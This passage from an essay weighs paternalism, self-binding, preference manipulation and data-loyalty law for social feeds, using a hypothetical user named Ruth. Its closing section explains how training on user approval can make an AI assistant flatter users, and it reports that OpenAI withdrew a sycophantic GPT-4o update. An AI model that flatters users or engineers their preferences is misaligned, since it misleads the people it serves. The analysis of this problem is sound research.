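Thaler and Sunstein would look for the preference that remains once a person's errors are removed. Infante and colleagues reply with two imaginary cafeteria customers. Joe picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings along with perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control, so he knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no rule of logic or economics determines how he should weigh health against enjoyment, so he may conclude that neither option is better overall. If he then takes whichever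 is at the front, he makes no error. The cafeteria manager therefore can't decide where to put the cake by asking what a perfectly rational Joe would choose.

They conclude that economists have assumed, without evidence, that a rational agent is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They accept that people make mistakes. A customer who wants the cheapest electricity but signs up for a more expensive tariff has made one, because prices rank the tariffs objectively. Ruth makes a similar mistake if she clicks on an advertisement thinking it is news. There is no such objective ranking for the quarrel and the pensions explainer.

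Among philosophers, they mainly criticised Daniel Hausman, who had defended correcting people's preferences for mistakes before using them to measure welfare. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a response to his comments on their paper, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends corrected preferences in another way, replacing the inner agent with structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the strange psychology, but a demand for consistency only rules out the students keeping both $7.12 and $3.12, and doesn't determine which they should give up.

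People can sometimes settle such conflicts for themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices. The first was between a certain $500,000 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. He initially preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice.

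So he pictured a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the first 11 matter. On those, the safer option always pays $500,000, while the riskier one pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11. When he compared the options this way, he preferred the safer one in both choices and felt that he had corrected an error.

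Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict between his choices. A different line of thought might have led him to take the risk both times. Reflection of this kind partly creates a preference instead of uncovering one. That is a reason for the operator to let Ruth reflect for herself, since an operator that works out her conclusion for her may be inventing it.

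They suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public decision-makers as their agents, and point out that a principal who knows her choices depend on context might still want her agent to respect them. This model is attractive for a fiduciary, but it only helps once there is a choice to respect. By deciding what goes at the top, the operator creates the context that Ruth's choice will depend on.

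### Ulysses and the right to bind oneself

Many of Ruth's conflicts are between what she wants now and what she wanted earlier. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Jon Elster used this as the central example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they decide now to set up something in the outside world that makes them more likely to carry out another decision later. Ruth binds herself if she sets an app to close at ten, but not if she only promises herself silently that she'll stop reading then.

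Explaining how self-binding works doesn't settle whether the earlier self has any right to bind the later one. Ulysses is an easy case. He foresaw that he would want to go to the Sirens and knew that their song would cause it. Giving in would have killed him, and he could expect to be grateful once the ship was out of earshot. The case for enforcing Ruth's time limit is usually weaker. When she set it on Sunday, she may have foreseen an ordinary evening of quarrels, but not the night when the council votes on closing her hospital.

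An earlier wish seems to have less authority the longer ago it was formed. Brandt imagined a boy of six who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone thinks the man of fifty owes the boy the ride. Brandt also imagined a convinced sceptic who spends most of his life wanting no priest at his deathbed and then, dying, asks for one. The sceptic's earlier wish was considered and lasted for decades, yet it is far from obvious that anyone should turn the priest away.

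Ronald Dworkin thought that earlier wishes of this kind could have authority even over a contented person. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter sandwiches. Dworkin asked what her carers should do if, years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia.

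Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier decision is still her most recent judgment on the subject. Dworkin concluded that her right to autonomy supported following it, although he allowed that carers might have other reasons for treating someone who plainly enjoyed her life.

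Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995 that people who sign such documents have little idea what dementia will be like for them, and may expect to be miserable when they would be content. She added that many people take life a day at a time and don't care whether it forms a coherent whole. She also argued that carers can see the current patient's interests, and that this patient may have little in common with the earlier self whose convictions the document would protect. Dresser would not let an earlier document deprive a contented patient of life-prolonging treatment.

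Dresser seems more persuasive about Margo, because following the document would take away everything she still has. Dworkin's argument is stronger when less is at stake, as with the lifelong vegetarian who now reaches for sausages. But neither does much to support an operator that wants to hold Ruth to an old wish. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo being unable to reconsider, whereas Ruth can, and if she does so while thinking clearly, his own view of autonomy favours her new decision.

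Ruth might also say on Sunday that she will ask for more time on Tuesday and that the app should refuse. The operator then has an instruction about how to treat a later instruction, as Ulysses's crew did. A lawyer couldn't treat such an instruction as final, since her client could revoke it, but a feed can use a waiting period like the one in the phone-limits experiment. If Ruth still wants to read about the council vote after 20 minutes, she can. An absolute lock would be harder to justify, but if she knowingly chose one for one app and one week, she would lose little and would have good reason to complain if the operator ignored her choice.

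### What if the feed created the wish?

So far the conflicting wishes have all been Ruth's own, but a recommender can also change what she wants. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a system trained to predict users can improve its predictions by making users more predictable. Other researchers have produced this effect in simulations.

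Micah Carroll and three colleagues (2022) proposed estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would shift its users' preferences, and penalising it for shifts that stray too far from a safe range. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative strategies and still kept users engaged. Deciding which shifts are safe is difficult. For practical purposes, they defined a natural shift as one that users would undergo if they saw random recommendations.

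Ashton and Franklin think the reasoning is promising but object that it ignores which changes users welcome. Suppose the feed introduces Ruth to jazz, and after a month she loves it and is glad she found it. A random feed would rarely have shown her jazz, so the penalty would discourage this change. But a random selection from a pool full of angry posts might make her angrier, and that change would count as natural. They make the same criticism of another proposal, which would serve each user according to the preferences she would have had if she had never used the system. This removes the incentive to manipulate her but also ignores what she is glad to have learned.

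Their alternative relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film and wishes she didn't. People may also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to start liking them. A person may also care how her tastes change, and accept a change that comes from study but reject the same change if somebody engineers it. The operator could ask Ruth for consent before recommending something likely to change her, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has concluded about her tastes and let her correct it.

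A recommender that had to respect Ruth's meta-preferences might change those instead, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. Watson raised this problem against Frankfurt, whose account has no defence against it. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom somebody else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. On his account, the addict's wish is still his own. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to love their place, wouldn't also have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He admits that his own theory faces the same difficulty.

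Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give two further reasons not to favour reflective preferences automatically. First, a weak meta-preference shouldn't always override a strong ordinary one. If Ruth loves detective stories and mildly wishes she didn't, her wish is a poor reason to take them away. Second, the usual tests for an ideal preference, such as calm, time and full information, themselves express a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge when they are excited or moved, and a calm questionnaire would miss these.

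### Four users

How much these disagreements matter in practice depends on the user. Ruth reads quarrels when she is tired and regrets it the next morning. Omar watches light comedy every evening and does not regret it. Grace asks for lectures on economics because her friends admire people who watch them, and feels guilty when she skips them. Ben used to watch football, but over a year his feed has given him a taste for celebrity trials, which he now enthusiastically defends.

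| User | Frankfurt: what does the user want to be moved by? | Watson: what does the user value? | Brandt and Railton: what would the user want if fully informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Fewer quarrels | Fewer quarrels | Probably fewer quarrels |
| Omar | Nothing against comedy | Comedy, as something he enjoys | Comedy, unless he would prefer something he hasn't tried |
| Grace | Lectures | Lectures only if she judges them worthwhile herself | Lectures only if the wish survives the facts |
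| Ben | Trials | Trials, if he thinks them worth his time | Trials, if his taste survives the facts |

Ruth's case is the easiest. She disowns the impulse, doesn't value what it gets her, and has acted on it often enough to be well informed. Even an economist who doubts that Ruth has consistent underlying preferences could offer her a setting that shows fewer quarrels, since choosing to use it would be a choice like any other. The operator should offer it and check that her regret lasts.

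The theories also agree about Omar, though a careless operator could misread his preferences. If a survey asked what he would ideally watch, he might score documentaries slightly higher, as people do. That wouldn't mean he regrets watching comedy, and he has never wished it appealed to him less. Full information could change what he wants only if there were something he would like better. That possibility is a reason to suggest a documentary now and then, but not to demote comedy.

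These philosophers would judge Grace's wish differently. She does want to be moved by a desire for lectures, and Frankfurt places no conditions on where such a wish comes from. Watson would ask whether she sees any value in the lectures or merely feels the pressure. Brandt would expect the wish to fade if she had picked it up from her friends' admiration and a few dull evenings could rid her of it. Railton's test could go either way, because Grace-Plus knows how much her friends' good opinion matters to Grace and might decide that it is worth an hour of economics a week. No amount of data about Grace's clicks would settle this. The operator could show her a few lectures and later ask her privately, without suggesting an answer, whether she was glad to have watched them. If she still wants them, the operator should not tell her that the wish isn't really hers.

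Theories that consider only present wishes give little reason to object in Ben's case, since he likes the trials, endorses liking them and thinks them worth his time. If he were fully informed, he would know how he acquired the taste, which might or might not put him off. Carroll and his colleagues would compare the change in his preferences with the change a random feed would have produced, while Ashton and Franklin would ask whether he welcomed the change and how he feels about the way it happened. He welcomes it now, but the feed may have produced that approval too.

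If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, English courts presume that he influenced her improperly, and he can keep it only by showing that she decided freely, for example after independent advice. No one has to prove that her generosity was insincere. An operator that earned money from Ben's new taste is in a comparable position, and his enthusiasm shouldn't be enough to show that its influence was proper. The operator could show him how his feed has changed over the year and offer to bring the football back for a month. If he returns to the trials after that, the operator has much better grounds for treating the taste as his own.

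## Does a best-interests duty make a platform paternalistic?

Suppose a law required the operator to offer Ben his football back. Ben likes the celebrity trials and hasn't complained, so he might ask why his tastes are anyone else's business. A duty to serve users' best interests raises that question because whoever owes the duty has to judge what those interests are. But the scholars who proposed such duties for platforms were mainly worried about companies using what they know about people against them.

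### From con artists to best interests

The best-known proposal comes from the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), he started from doctors, lawyers and accountants, who may not use what clients tell them against the clients' interests. In the United States, a stranger who learns someone's secret may have a constitutional right to publish it, but that person's lawyer generally doesn't. Balkin argued that some online services are more like the lawyer, because people have to trust them with sensitive information. Under his proposal, these services would owe duties to their users even if their terms of service promised nothing, and free speech would be a weaker defence against privacy laws.

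Balkin would still ask less of a platform than of a doctor. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* (2018), he points out that many online companies fund their services by making money from personal data, and that they want people to post in public even if they regret it later. People also expect a doctor, but not a search engine, to warn them about their diet. Platforms' central obligation is therefore that they must not "act like con artists", who win people's trust to get information and then work against them. An operator that learned when Ruth was tired and saved the political quarrels for those evenings might breach this obligation, but the obligation otherwise gives little guidance on how to rank her three posts.

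In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) argue that loyalty should mean a commitment to people's best interests rather than obedience. Their summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty suggests why. American privacy law relies on telling people about data practices and letting them choose, but Richards and Hartzog think that few people are really informed and that companies can engineer the choice. If loyalty only required obedience, a company could treat every tap on "I agree" as an instruction, even when it had engineered that choice.

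This is a good reason not to define loyalty as obedience alone. But a tap on "I agree" is the weakest sort of instruction, much weaker than muting a topic after a week's thought. Rejecting obedience to the tap doesn't settle what an operator should do if it thinks Ruth's considered instruction is bad for her.

### The model statute

Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, turned the idea of data loyalty into a model law for American states. The law has a broad duty of loyalty, backed by stricter rules for particular situations. The broad duty forbids companies to handle personal data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of "trusting parties", the people who entrust companies with their data and online experiences.

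Under the statute, a practice conflicts with those interests if it brings about a "disproportionate allocation of benefits in favor of the covered entity", judged against the risks that trusting parties bear individually and collectively. (A covered entity is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and small businesses are exempt.) Elsewhere in the essay, the definition requires a "significantly disproportionate" allocation, which would permit more practices. The risks include injury, lost money, distress, manipulation, discrimination and a category called "loss", which covers captured attention, loneliness and missed opportunities, so an evening wasted on quarrels could count.

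The duty extends only as far as a person's exposure, meaning how vulnerable she has made herself by trusting the company. Richards and colleagues explain that Google would not have to remind Android users to brush their teeth, but a dental health app might, depending on what it had promised. Neither could sell a user's data to an insurer who might use it against her.

Critics had objected that a company can't know what is best for each user. The statute addresses this by referring to "reasonable trusting parties" and treating their interests collectively. If the interests of different groups conflict, the company should put the most vulnerable group first. This makes the duty easier to apply but less focused on the individual. Lady Hale refused to replace a patient's wishes with those of a reasonable patient, and Ruth's campaign to save the hospital may lead her to want things that a reasonable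 user wouldn't. The standard is sensible for deciding what no company may do to anyone, but an operator that used it to rank Ruth's feed would be serving a hypothetical average user instead of Ruth.

The specific rules cover collecting data, personalising services, controlling who else gets the data, influencing users through design, and managing contact between users. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, had proposed rules in the same areas, partly to answer the charge that loyalty is too vague. The rules are fairly clear about data. A company may collect only what it strictly needs for the service a person requested or for a legitimate interest of its own, and it may not target advertisements based on that person's activity on other companies' sites. The rules are much less clear about ranking. The essay's discussion of personalisation accepts that relevant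 recommendations can be desirable, but concentrates on discrimination and advertising.

The model statute also departs from ordinary fiduciary law, in which informed consent can excuse many conflicts of interest. Under the statute, "consent does not factor into the best interests calculus". Ruth can choose a service and change its settings, but she can't authorise a disloyal practice or waive the duty. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which shoppers can't consent to unsafe food. A company that breached the duty might have to give up its gains as well as pay for Ruth's losses.

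### Engagement as a legal wrong

Richards and Hartzog later proposed a rule aimed more directly at feeds. *Against Engagement* (2024) would make engagement a legal wrong when an organisation uses data or design "in an unfair, deceptive, or abusive way" to affect how much people take part in an online service. Participation covers how long people stay, how often they interact and how much of themselves they expose.

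Richards and Hartzog don't object to engagement itself. People can benefit from losing themselves in a book or a film, and some apps hold their attention to teach them a language or help them save money. In American consumer finance law, an "abusive" practice is roughly one that interferes with people's ability to make rational decisions. Richards and Hartzog would have lawmakers examine practices such as endless scrolling and constant notifications.

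This definition draws the line in about the right place. It would cover the "chips" that make it harder for Ruth to stop, but not the "salad". But session length doesn't distinguish the two, so enforcing the rule would require evidence that platforms often don't collect.

The rule can also apply to open attempts to increase engagement. An operator could still break it even if it told Ruth plainly that it ranked posts by how long they would keep her watching. Richards and Hartzog accept that such practices are hard to separate from the advertising and social pressure that people put up with in ordinary life.

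### What two bills would require

Senator Brian Schatz first introduced the Data Care Act in 2018. That version prohibited a use of personal data only if it met two conditions. The use had to benefit the company at the user's expense, and it had to either cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

Schatz and twelve other senators introduced the current version of the Data Care Act on 18 December 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Data Care Act of 2025*. Congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025* describes duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and a ban on using data to harm users or gain an unfair advantage over them. The Federal Trade Commission would write detailed rules, and companies could not use contracts to waive users' rights. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's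 *Data Care Act of 2025*.

The 2019 version of the New York Privacy Act was much more demanding. It would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to the companies' own interests, and this duty would have overridden any duty to shareholders. Neither that bill nor the 2023 version passed.

The political quarrel would easily pass the 2018 federal test, because it does Ruth no physical or financial harm and nobody is shocked to find a political argument on social media. Under the 2019 New York wording, a company would have had to justify the quarrel's position by Ruth's interests alone, which would have required a detailed view of what those interests were. The New York bill would therefore have given companies more reason to make judgments about her life, although the federal bill leaves them freer to profit from her impulses.

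### Can a company serve both users and shareholders?

The most influential critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019). They agree with Balkin that the law should restrain large platforms but doubt that fiduciary duties are the way to do it.

In a shorter statement of their case, Khan and Pozen argue that directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what helps users will often hurt shareholders. They don't see how the company could favour users without giving up advertising based on people's behaviour, which Balkin was willing to let it keep. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to let them talk to their friends. Surveys also suggest that more than two-thirds of its users don't know it collects data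 to classify their interests, so it is hard to say they have given informed consent. Khan and Pozen fear that fiduciary duties would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' market power and business model.

Andrew Tuch, a professor of corporate law, argues in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that a company's duties to its users don't conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders, because directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. If the law obliges a company to serve its users, the directors can't break that law to raise profits, just as they couldn't dump chemicals in a river. Courts also rarely fault directors for failing to maximise shareholder value. Lawyers believe this has happened only once outside takeovers, in a 1919 case in which Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do good and only incidentally to make money.

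Banks already work under duties to both clients and shareholders. When the online toy seller eToys went bankrupt, it sued Goldman Sachs, arguing that the bank had owed it fiduciary duties when managing the sale of eToys's shares to the public. New York's highest court let that claim go ahead in 2005. Neither the judges nor Goldman suggested that the directors' duties to the bank's own shareholders barred the claim.

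Tuch also argues that a company with strong selfish incentives can still be a fiduciary, since those incentives are often the reason people need protection. It might be good if strict duties forced a platform to change its business. He concedes that the duties would disrupt these businesses less if users could consent to conflicts, as clients usually can. The model statute removes that option, so it would probably require larger changes than Balkin's proposal.

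Tuch is right about the formal conflict, but part of Khan and Pozen's objection still holds. Directors can follow a clear instruction such as "Do not sell this data" whatever their shareholders want, but to serve users' best interests they must judge what those interests are. A company that earns more when Ruth reads quarrels has an incentive to conclude that quarrels are good for her, and it could do so without consciously breaking the law.

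Daniel Solove, who proposed a similar idea before Balkin, complains on his blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the fiduciary comparison far too literally. He meant to borrow ideas from fiduciary law and adapt them. His reply is a fair defense of privacy rules in general, but the company still has a financial interest in how it interprets a vague duty.

### When is a ranking paternalistic?

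Khan and Pozen also observe that Facebook lacks professional expertise comparable to a doctor's. If doctors sometimes decide too quickly what is good for a patient, a company that has studied mainly what people click on should be even more careful about deciding what is good for Ruth.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) gives three conditions for paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because she believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests, values or good. The table applies these conditions to five things an operator might do.

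| What the operator does | Interferes with Ruth? | Without her consent? | Only for her good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the pensions explainer first when she has left the order open | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closes the app at ten because she asked it to | Only if she has changed her mind | No | Yes |
| Closes the app at ten because similar users like that | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly hides her cousin's posts because they upset her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
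| Moves a false rumour down to protect other people | Perhaps | Yes | No |

Only the third and fourth actions clearly meet all three conditions.

The first answer in the table is the most disputable. Nobody has a right to the top of Ruth's feed, but a post ranked 900th is effectively hidden from her. Any ordering of 1,700 posts, however, hides nearly all of them in this way. If that were enough to interfere with Ruth, every possible feed would interfere with her, and calling one paternalistic would not distinguish it from the others.

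A ranking can interfere with Ruth only if it departs from something she asked for or could reasonably expect. If she follows her cousin and has set her feed to show the newest posts first, an operator that quietly drops the cousin's posts overrides her decision. If she has left the order to the operator, there is no such decision to override. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, adds that people also decide whether to make a choice themselves or leave it to others. Someone who would rather not sort 1,700 posts has decided to let somebody else do it, and Sunstein thinks we should generally respect such decisions because we are not paternalists.

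### The dispute over Click-Gap

Philosophers have debated one such change, a ranking rule called Click-Gap that Facebook introduced in April 2019 to slow the spread of misinformation. *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* (Donohue, 2023) explains that the rule compared the clicks a website got from Facebook with those it got from the rest of the internet. Suppose a newspaper and a fake news site each get 40,000 clicks from Facebook, but the newspaper gets 200,000 from elsewhere and the fake news site gets 500. Click-Gap would move the fake news site's links down because almost all its clicks come from Facebook. The rule didn't check whether any article was true, and it could also penalise a small but honest publication.

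Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called Facebook's Click-Gap rule paternalistic but justified. By their definition, a company acts paternalistically if it does something regardless of what it believes users want, and only because it thinks users will be better off. Here users would benefit by being better informed. Facebook applied the rule to everyone, including people who would have preferred the old feed. Rubel and his colleagues thought everyone affected could reasonably endorse the rule, since it did not threaten users' autonomy and was unlikely to harm them.

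Their definition omits Dworkin's condition about interference, and Donohue shows why that is a problem. A driver who stops at a red light purely for a pedestrian's sake, without caring whether the pedestrian wants her to stop, would count as a paternalist. The charity running Ruth's feed would too, whenever it ranked a post for her benefit without considering her preferences.

Donohue also objects to making paternalism depend so heavily on motive. If paternalism consists in acting for users' good, an ethics committee could most easily help a platform avoid it by advising the platform to stop caring about its users. A feed ranked purely for advertising revenue would never be paternalistic, but that is no reason to prefer it. Companies also rarely have a single motive. Facebook probably wanted to protect its reputation as well as inform its users, in which case Click-Gap wasn't paternalistic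 even on its critics' definition. The objection also applies to Dworkin's third condition. An operator that closed Ruth's app at ten partly to help her and partly to please a regulator would treat her no better than one that acted only for her sake.

Donohue thinks the wrong in paternalism is taking over a decision that belongs to someone else. A mother may insist that her son wear a coat in freezing weather, but if she also insists on a particular colour for no good reason, she takes over a decision that should be his. Donohue thinks decisions about how to arrange a feed belong partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society. She offers three tentative reasons: Facebook influences what a huge number of people believe, many of them can't get the same benefits elsewhere, and users helped to build a service that the company keeps changing.

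This account explains more than the argument about motives, although it leaves open where the boundaries lie. It would be natural to let Ruth decide which topics to follow and when to stop reading, while the operator removes links to malicious software without asking her. Who should decide the order of the posts is less clear. Donohue doubts that users have a strict right to opt out of changes like Click-Gap, because opting out could defeat a measure against misinformation. That reason applies only when a change protects other people. If an operator moves quarrels down purely for Ruth's sake, it should let her move them back up, because doing so doesn't weaken anyone else's protection.

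### Correcting means and replacing ends

Even an act that meets Dworkin's conditions may be justified. Philosophers illustrate the main disagreement with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him only to make sure he knew about the danger and was acting voluntarily. If he knew and still wanted to cross, she would let him, but a hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

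Soft paternalism would permit an operator to warn Ruth that what looks like a news story is an advertisement. It might also permit the operator to remind her, when she opens a quarrel at eleven at night, that she had asked to see fewer of them. If she still wants to read it, the soft paternalist has no further reason to stop her. A rule against abusive engagement fits this view well, because it protects people's ability to decide and leaves the decision to them.

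Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with the means people choose from interfering with their ends. Making someone wear a seat belt interferes only with her means if she values safety above convenience but never bothers to put one on. If she prefers to drive without one and accepts the risk, it overrides her ends. Sunstein compares the measures he favours to a satellite navigation device, which helps drivers get where they already want to go.

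When users have told a recommender their goals, it can help them reach those goals without changing them. If Grace wants to understand inflation, replacing a misleading lecture with a reliable one helps her reach that goal. If Omar wants to laugh and the operator shows him a documentary because it considers documentaries more worthwhile, it has replaced his goal with its own.

Ruth's case is harder because her end is in doubt. She may want the quarrel and accept a worse evening, though an operator could say that she wants a calm evening and that quarrels are a bad way to get one. Sunstein reports a similar objection from antipaternalists, who suggest that people may simply like brownies and fudge, and that experts mistake their enjoyment for weak self-control. If an operator treats every unhealthy click as a poor means to the user's ends, it can replace those ends while believing that it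 is only helping her reach them.

The best protection against paternalism is to make the operator rely on evidence from Ruth herself. She may have said that she wants fewer quarrels, regretted them the next morning, or set a limit and kept it. Without such evidence, even a well-meaning operator is guessing at her goals.

### Is it paternalistic to ignore consent?

Like an operator, a legislature that adopted the model statute could be paternalistic, because it would be making decisions for users. Suppose Omar understands exactly how a company would use his data and agrees to it in exchange for a free film service. If that use counts as disloyal, his agreement makes no difference, and he may lose a bargain he wanted.

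The law would restrain the company and affect Omar only indirectly. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism because it restricts some people in order to protect others. A ban on selling cigarettes is an example, and it can still frustrate a smoker who knows the risks.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has defended similar rules in contract law. A court that refuses to enforce an exploitative contract may be declining to help the stronger party exploit someone, rather than judging that the weaker party chose badly. A legislature could reject Omar's consent for the same reason. His data may also reveal things about his friends, who haven't consented, and the statute counts collective risks as well as individual ones.

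These arguments work well for data that the film service doesn't need, but they are weaker for a feature that a user values for itself. If Omar wanted episodes to play one after another and understood that this would keep him watching, a law that banned the feature for his own sake would be paternalistic. The statute preserves users' freedom to adjust their settings, so a court could perhaps treat Omar's preference as a choice about the service and not as consent to a disloyal practice. The court would need to distinguish the two carefully, because a company might try to disguise any disloyal practice as a setting.

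### Can loyalty do without a theory of the user's good?

A defender of these duties could say that the worry about paternalism is misplaced, because loyalty, read narrowly, only requires a fiduciary to avoid conflicts of interest and self-dealing. She can do both without knowing what makes a life go well. Richards and colleagues describe their broad duty this way, as a negative duty not to betray people, although Richards and Hartzog had earlier said that loyalty means promoting people's best interests.

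This reply works in many cases. With equal weights on Ruth's clicks, answers and mood, her friend's news scored 0.63, the pensions explainer 0.50 and the quarrel 0.33. If a company gives the quarrel a bonus of 0.4 because quarrels sell more advertisements, it scores 0.73 and moves to first place. A regulator doesn't need to know anything about Ruth to order the company to remove the bonus, which would return her friend's news to the top. The same approach works against selling her data or hiding the button that closes her account.

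The regulator has not shown that her friend's news deserves first place. It ranked first because the operator weighted the three signals equally, and a ban on self-dealing doesn't determine those weights. If the operator gave her answers enough weight, the explainer would rank first with no bonus for the company to remove.

A company could also hide its self-dealing in the weights. If it weighted clicks heavily enough, the quarrel would rank first even though the formula had no term for money. The regulator would then need either internal documents showing why the company had chosen those weights or an independent standard for reasonable weights, which would be at least a partial theory of what serves users.

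The model statute's definition of best interests raises the same problem, because it requires comparing a company's benefits with users' risks, and somebody has to decide what counts as a risk. If Ruth spends twenty extra minutes on a quarrel, she may have lost that time or used it as she wished. A court could not tell which without considering what she wanted from her evening.

The charity that runs Ruth's feed shows the rule's limits most clearly. The statute covers charities above a certain size, but this one gains nothing from its ranking, so it can hardly receive a disproportionate share of the benefits. It would satisfy the definition with almost any ranking, even though Kleinberg and colleagues used a model to show that a platform with the best intentions can make its users worse off. A footnote in the essay describes a different test, which weighs the risks to users against the benefits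 to both sides. The charity could fail that test, but only if a court was willing to judge how much good the feed did its users.

Fiduciary law would deal with the charity through the duty of care, which requires the operator to have an aim. The operator could base that aim on a list of worthwhile activities, but imposing the list on people who disagreed would be paternalistic. It could also find out what each user is trying to achieve, as an investment adviser does. It would then sometimes rank content differently from what Ruth's clicks suggest, but this would not make it paternalistic, because a click is a poor record of what she has decided.

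### Why children are different

Best-interests standards already apply to online services for children. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's *Age appropriate design* code makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under the code, services should also not use children's data in ways shown to be bad for their well-being. Richards and colleagues note that 2021 guidance from Ireland's data protection regulator has a "zero interference" principle that gives priority to the child's best interests.

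The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. They advise platforms to base recommendations on children's explicit signals, such as the topics they select and the feedback they give, ahead of signals inferred from behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time. They also advise keeping autoplay, push notifications and other features that encourage excessive use off by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform has complied with the Act.

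Even soft paternalists accept more protection for children, who often can't yet judge what they are agreeing to. The law presumes that adults can judge this for themselves. An operator can refuse to show a 13-year-old girl videos about extreme dieting, even if she explicitly asks for them, because they are likely to harm her, but it can't refuse to show Ruth, an adult, the political quarrels she asks for merely because it expects her to sleep badly.

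But the Commission still wanted platforms to consider what children want, and it preferred what they say to what they click on. Many of the experiments with adults tried the same approach. Similarly, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and requires adults to give weight to the child's views, depending on her age and maturity.

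Richards and colleagues oppose separate privacy rules for children and would give everyone the same protection, while letting companies consider age when they weigh risks. This makes sense for data rules, because few adults would miss having companies track them online. Content rules are harder to extend to adults, who have a stronger claim than children to read things that are bad for them. Default settings fall in between. An operator could turn off autoplay and late-night notifications for Ruth too without treating her like a child, as long as it told her and let her turn them back on.

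## What does loyalty require of AI assistants that learn from users' approval?

An operator that turns off Ruth's autoplay has to guess whether she minds, because a feed learns mainly from what she does. An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can ask her, and users can also rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up is a stated preference but usually not a reflective one, because people tend to give it in a second or two, before they have tried the advice. Although these ratings look like a better basis for loyalty than clicks, a developer that trains on them can end up with an assistant that flatters users.

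### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose Ruth writes a furious letter to the council leader about her hospital and asks an assistant for its opinion. The assistant could call the letter powerful and correct a comma, or it could point out that her second paragraph accuses the leader, without evidence, of taking bribes, and that the council will use this to dismiss the rest. She rates the reply that night, although by the next morning she would probably be glad the assistant had been frank.

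OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings can be used in training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model responds, much as the weights in a value model affect what a feed shows.

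A simplified version has two signals, a quality score from expert graders and the chance of a thumbs-up:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. Say the flattering reply scores 0.4 for quality and 0.9 for approval, and the frank one 0.8 and 0.5. With w = 0.2, the frank reply earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.50. With w = 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.62. In this example flattery wins whenever approval has more than half the weight, although nobody set out to reward it.

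AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that it can arise wherever developers train models on human raters' judgments, regardless of how the company makes money. If the charity that runs Ruth's feed trained an assistant this way, the assistant would have the same problem.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

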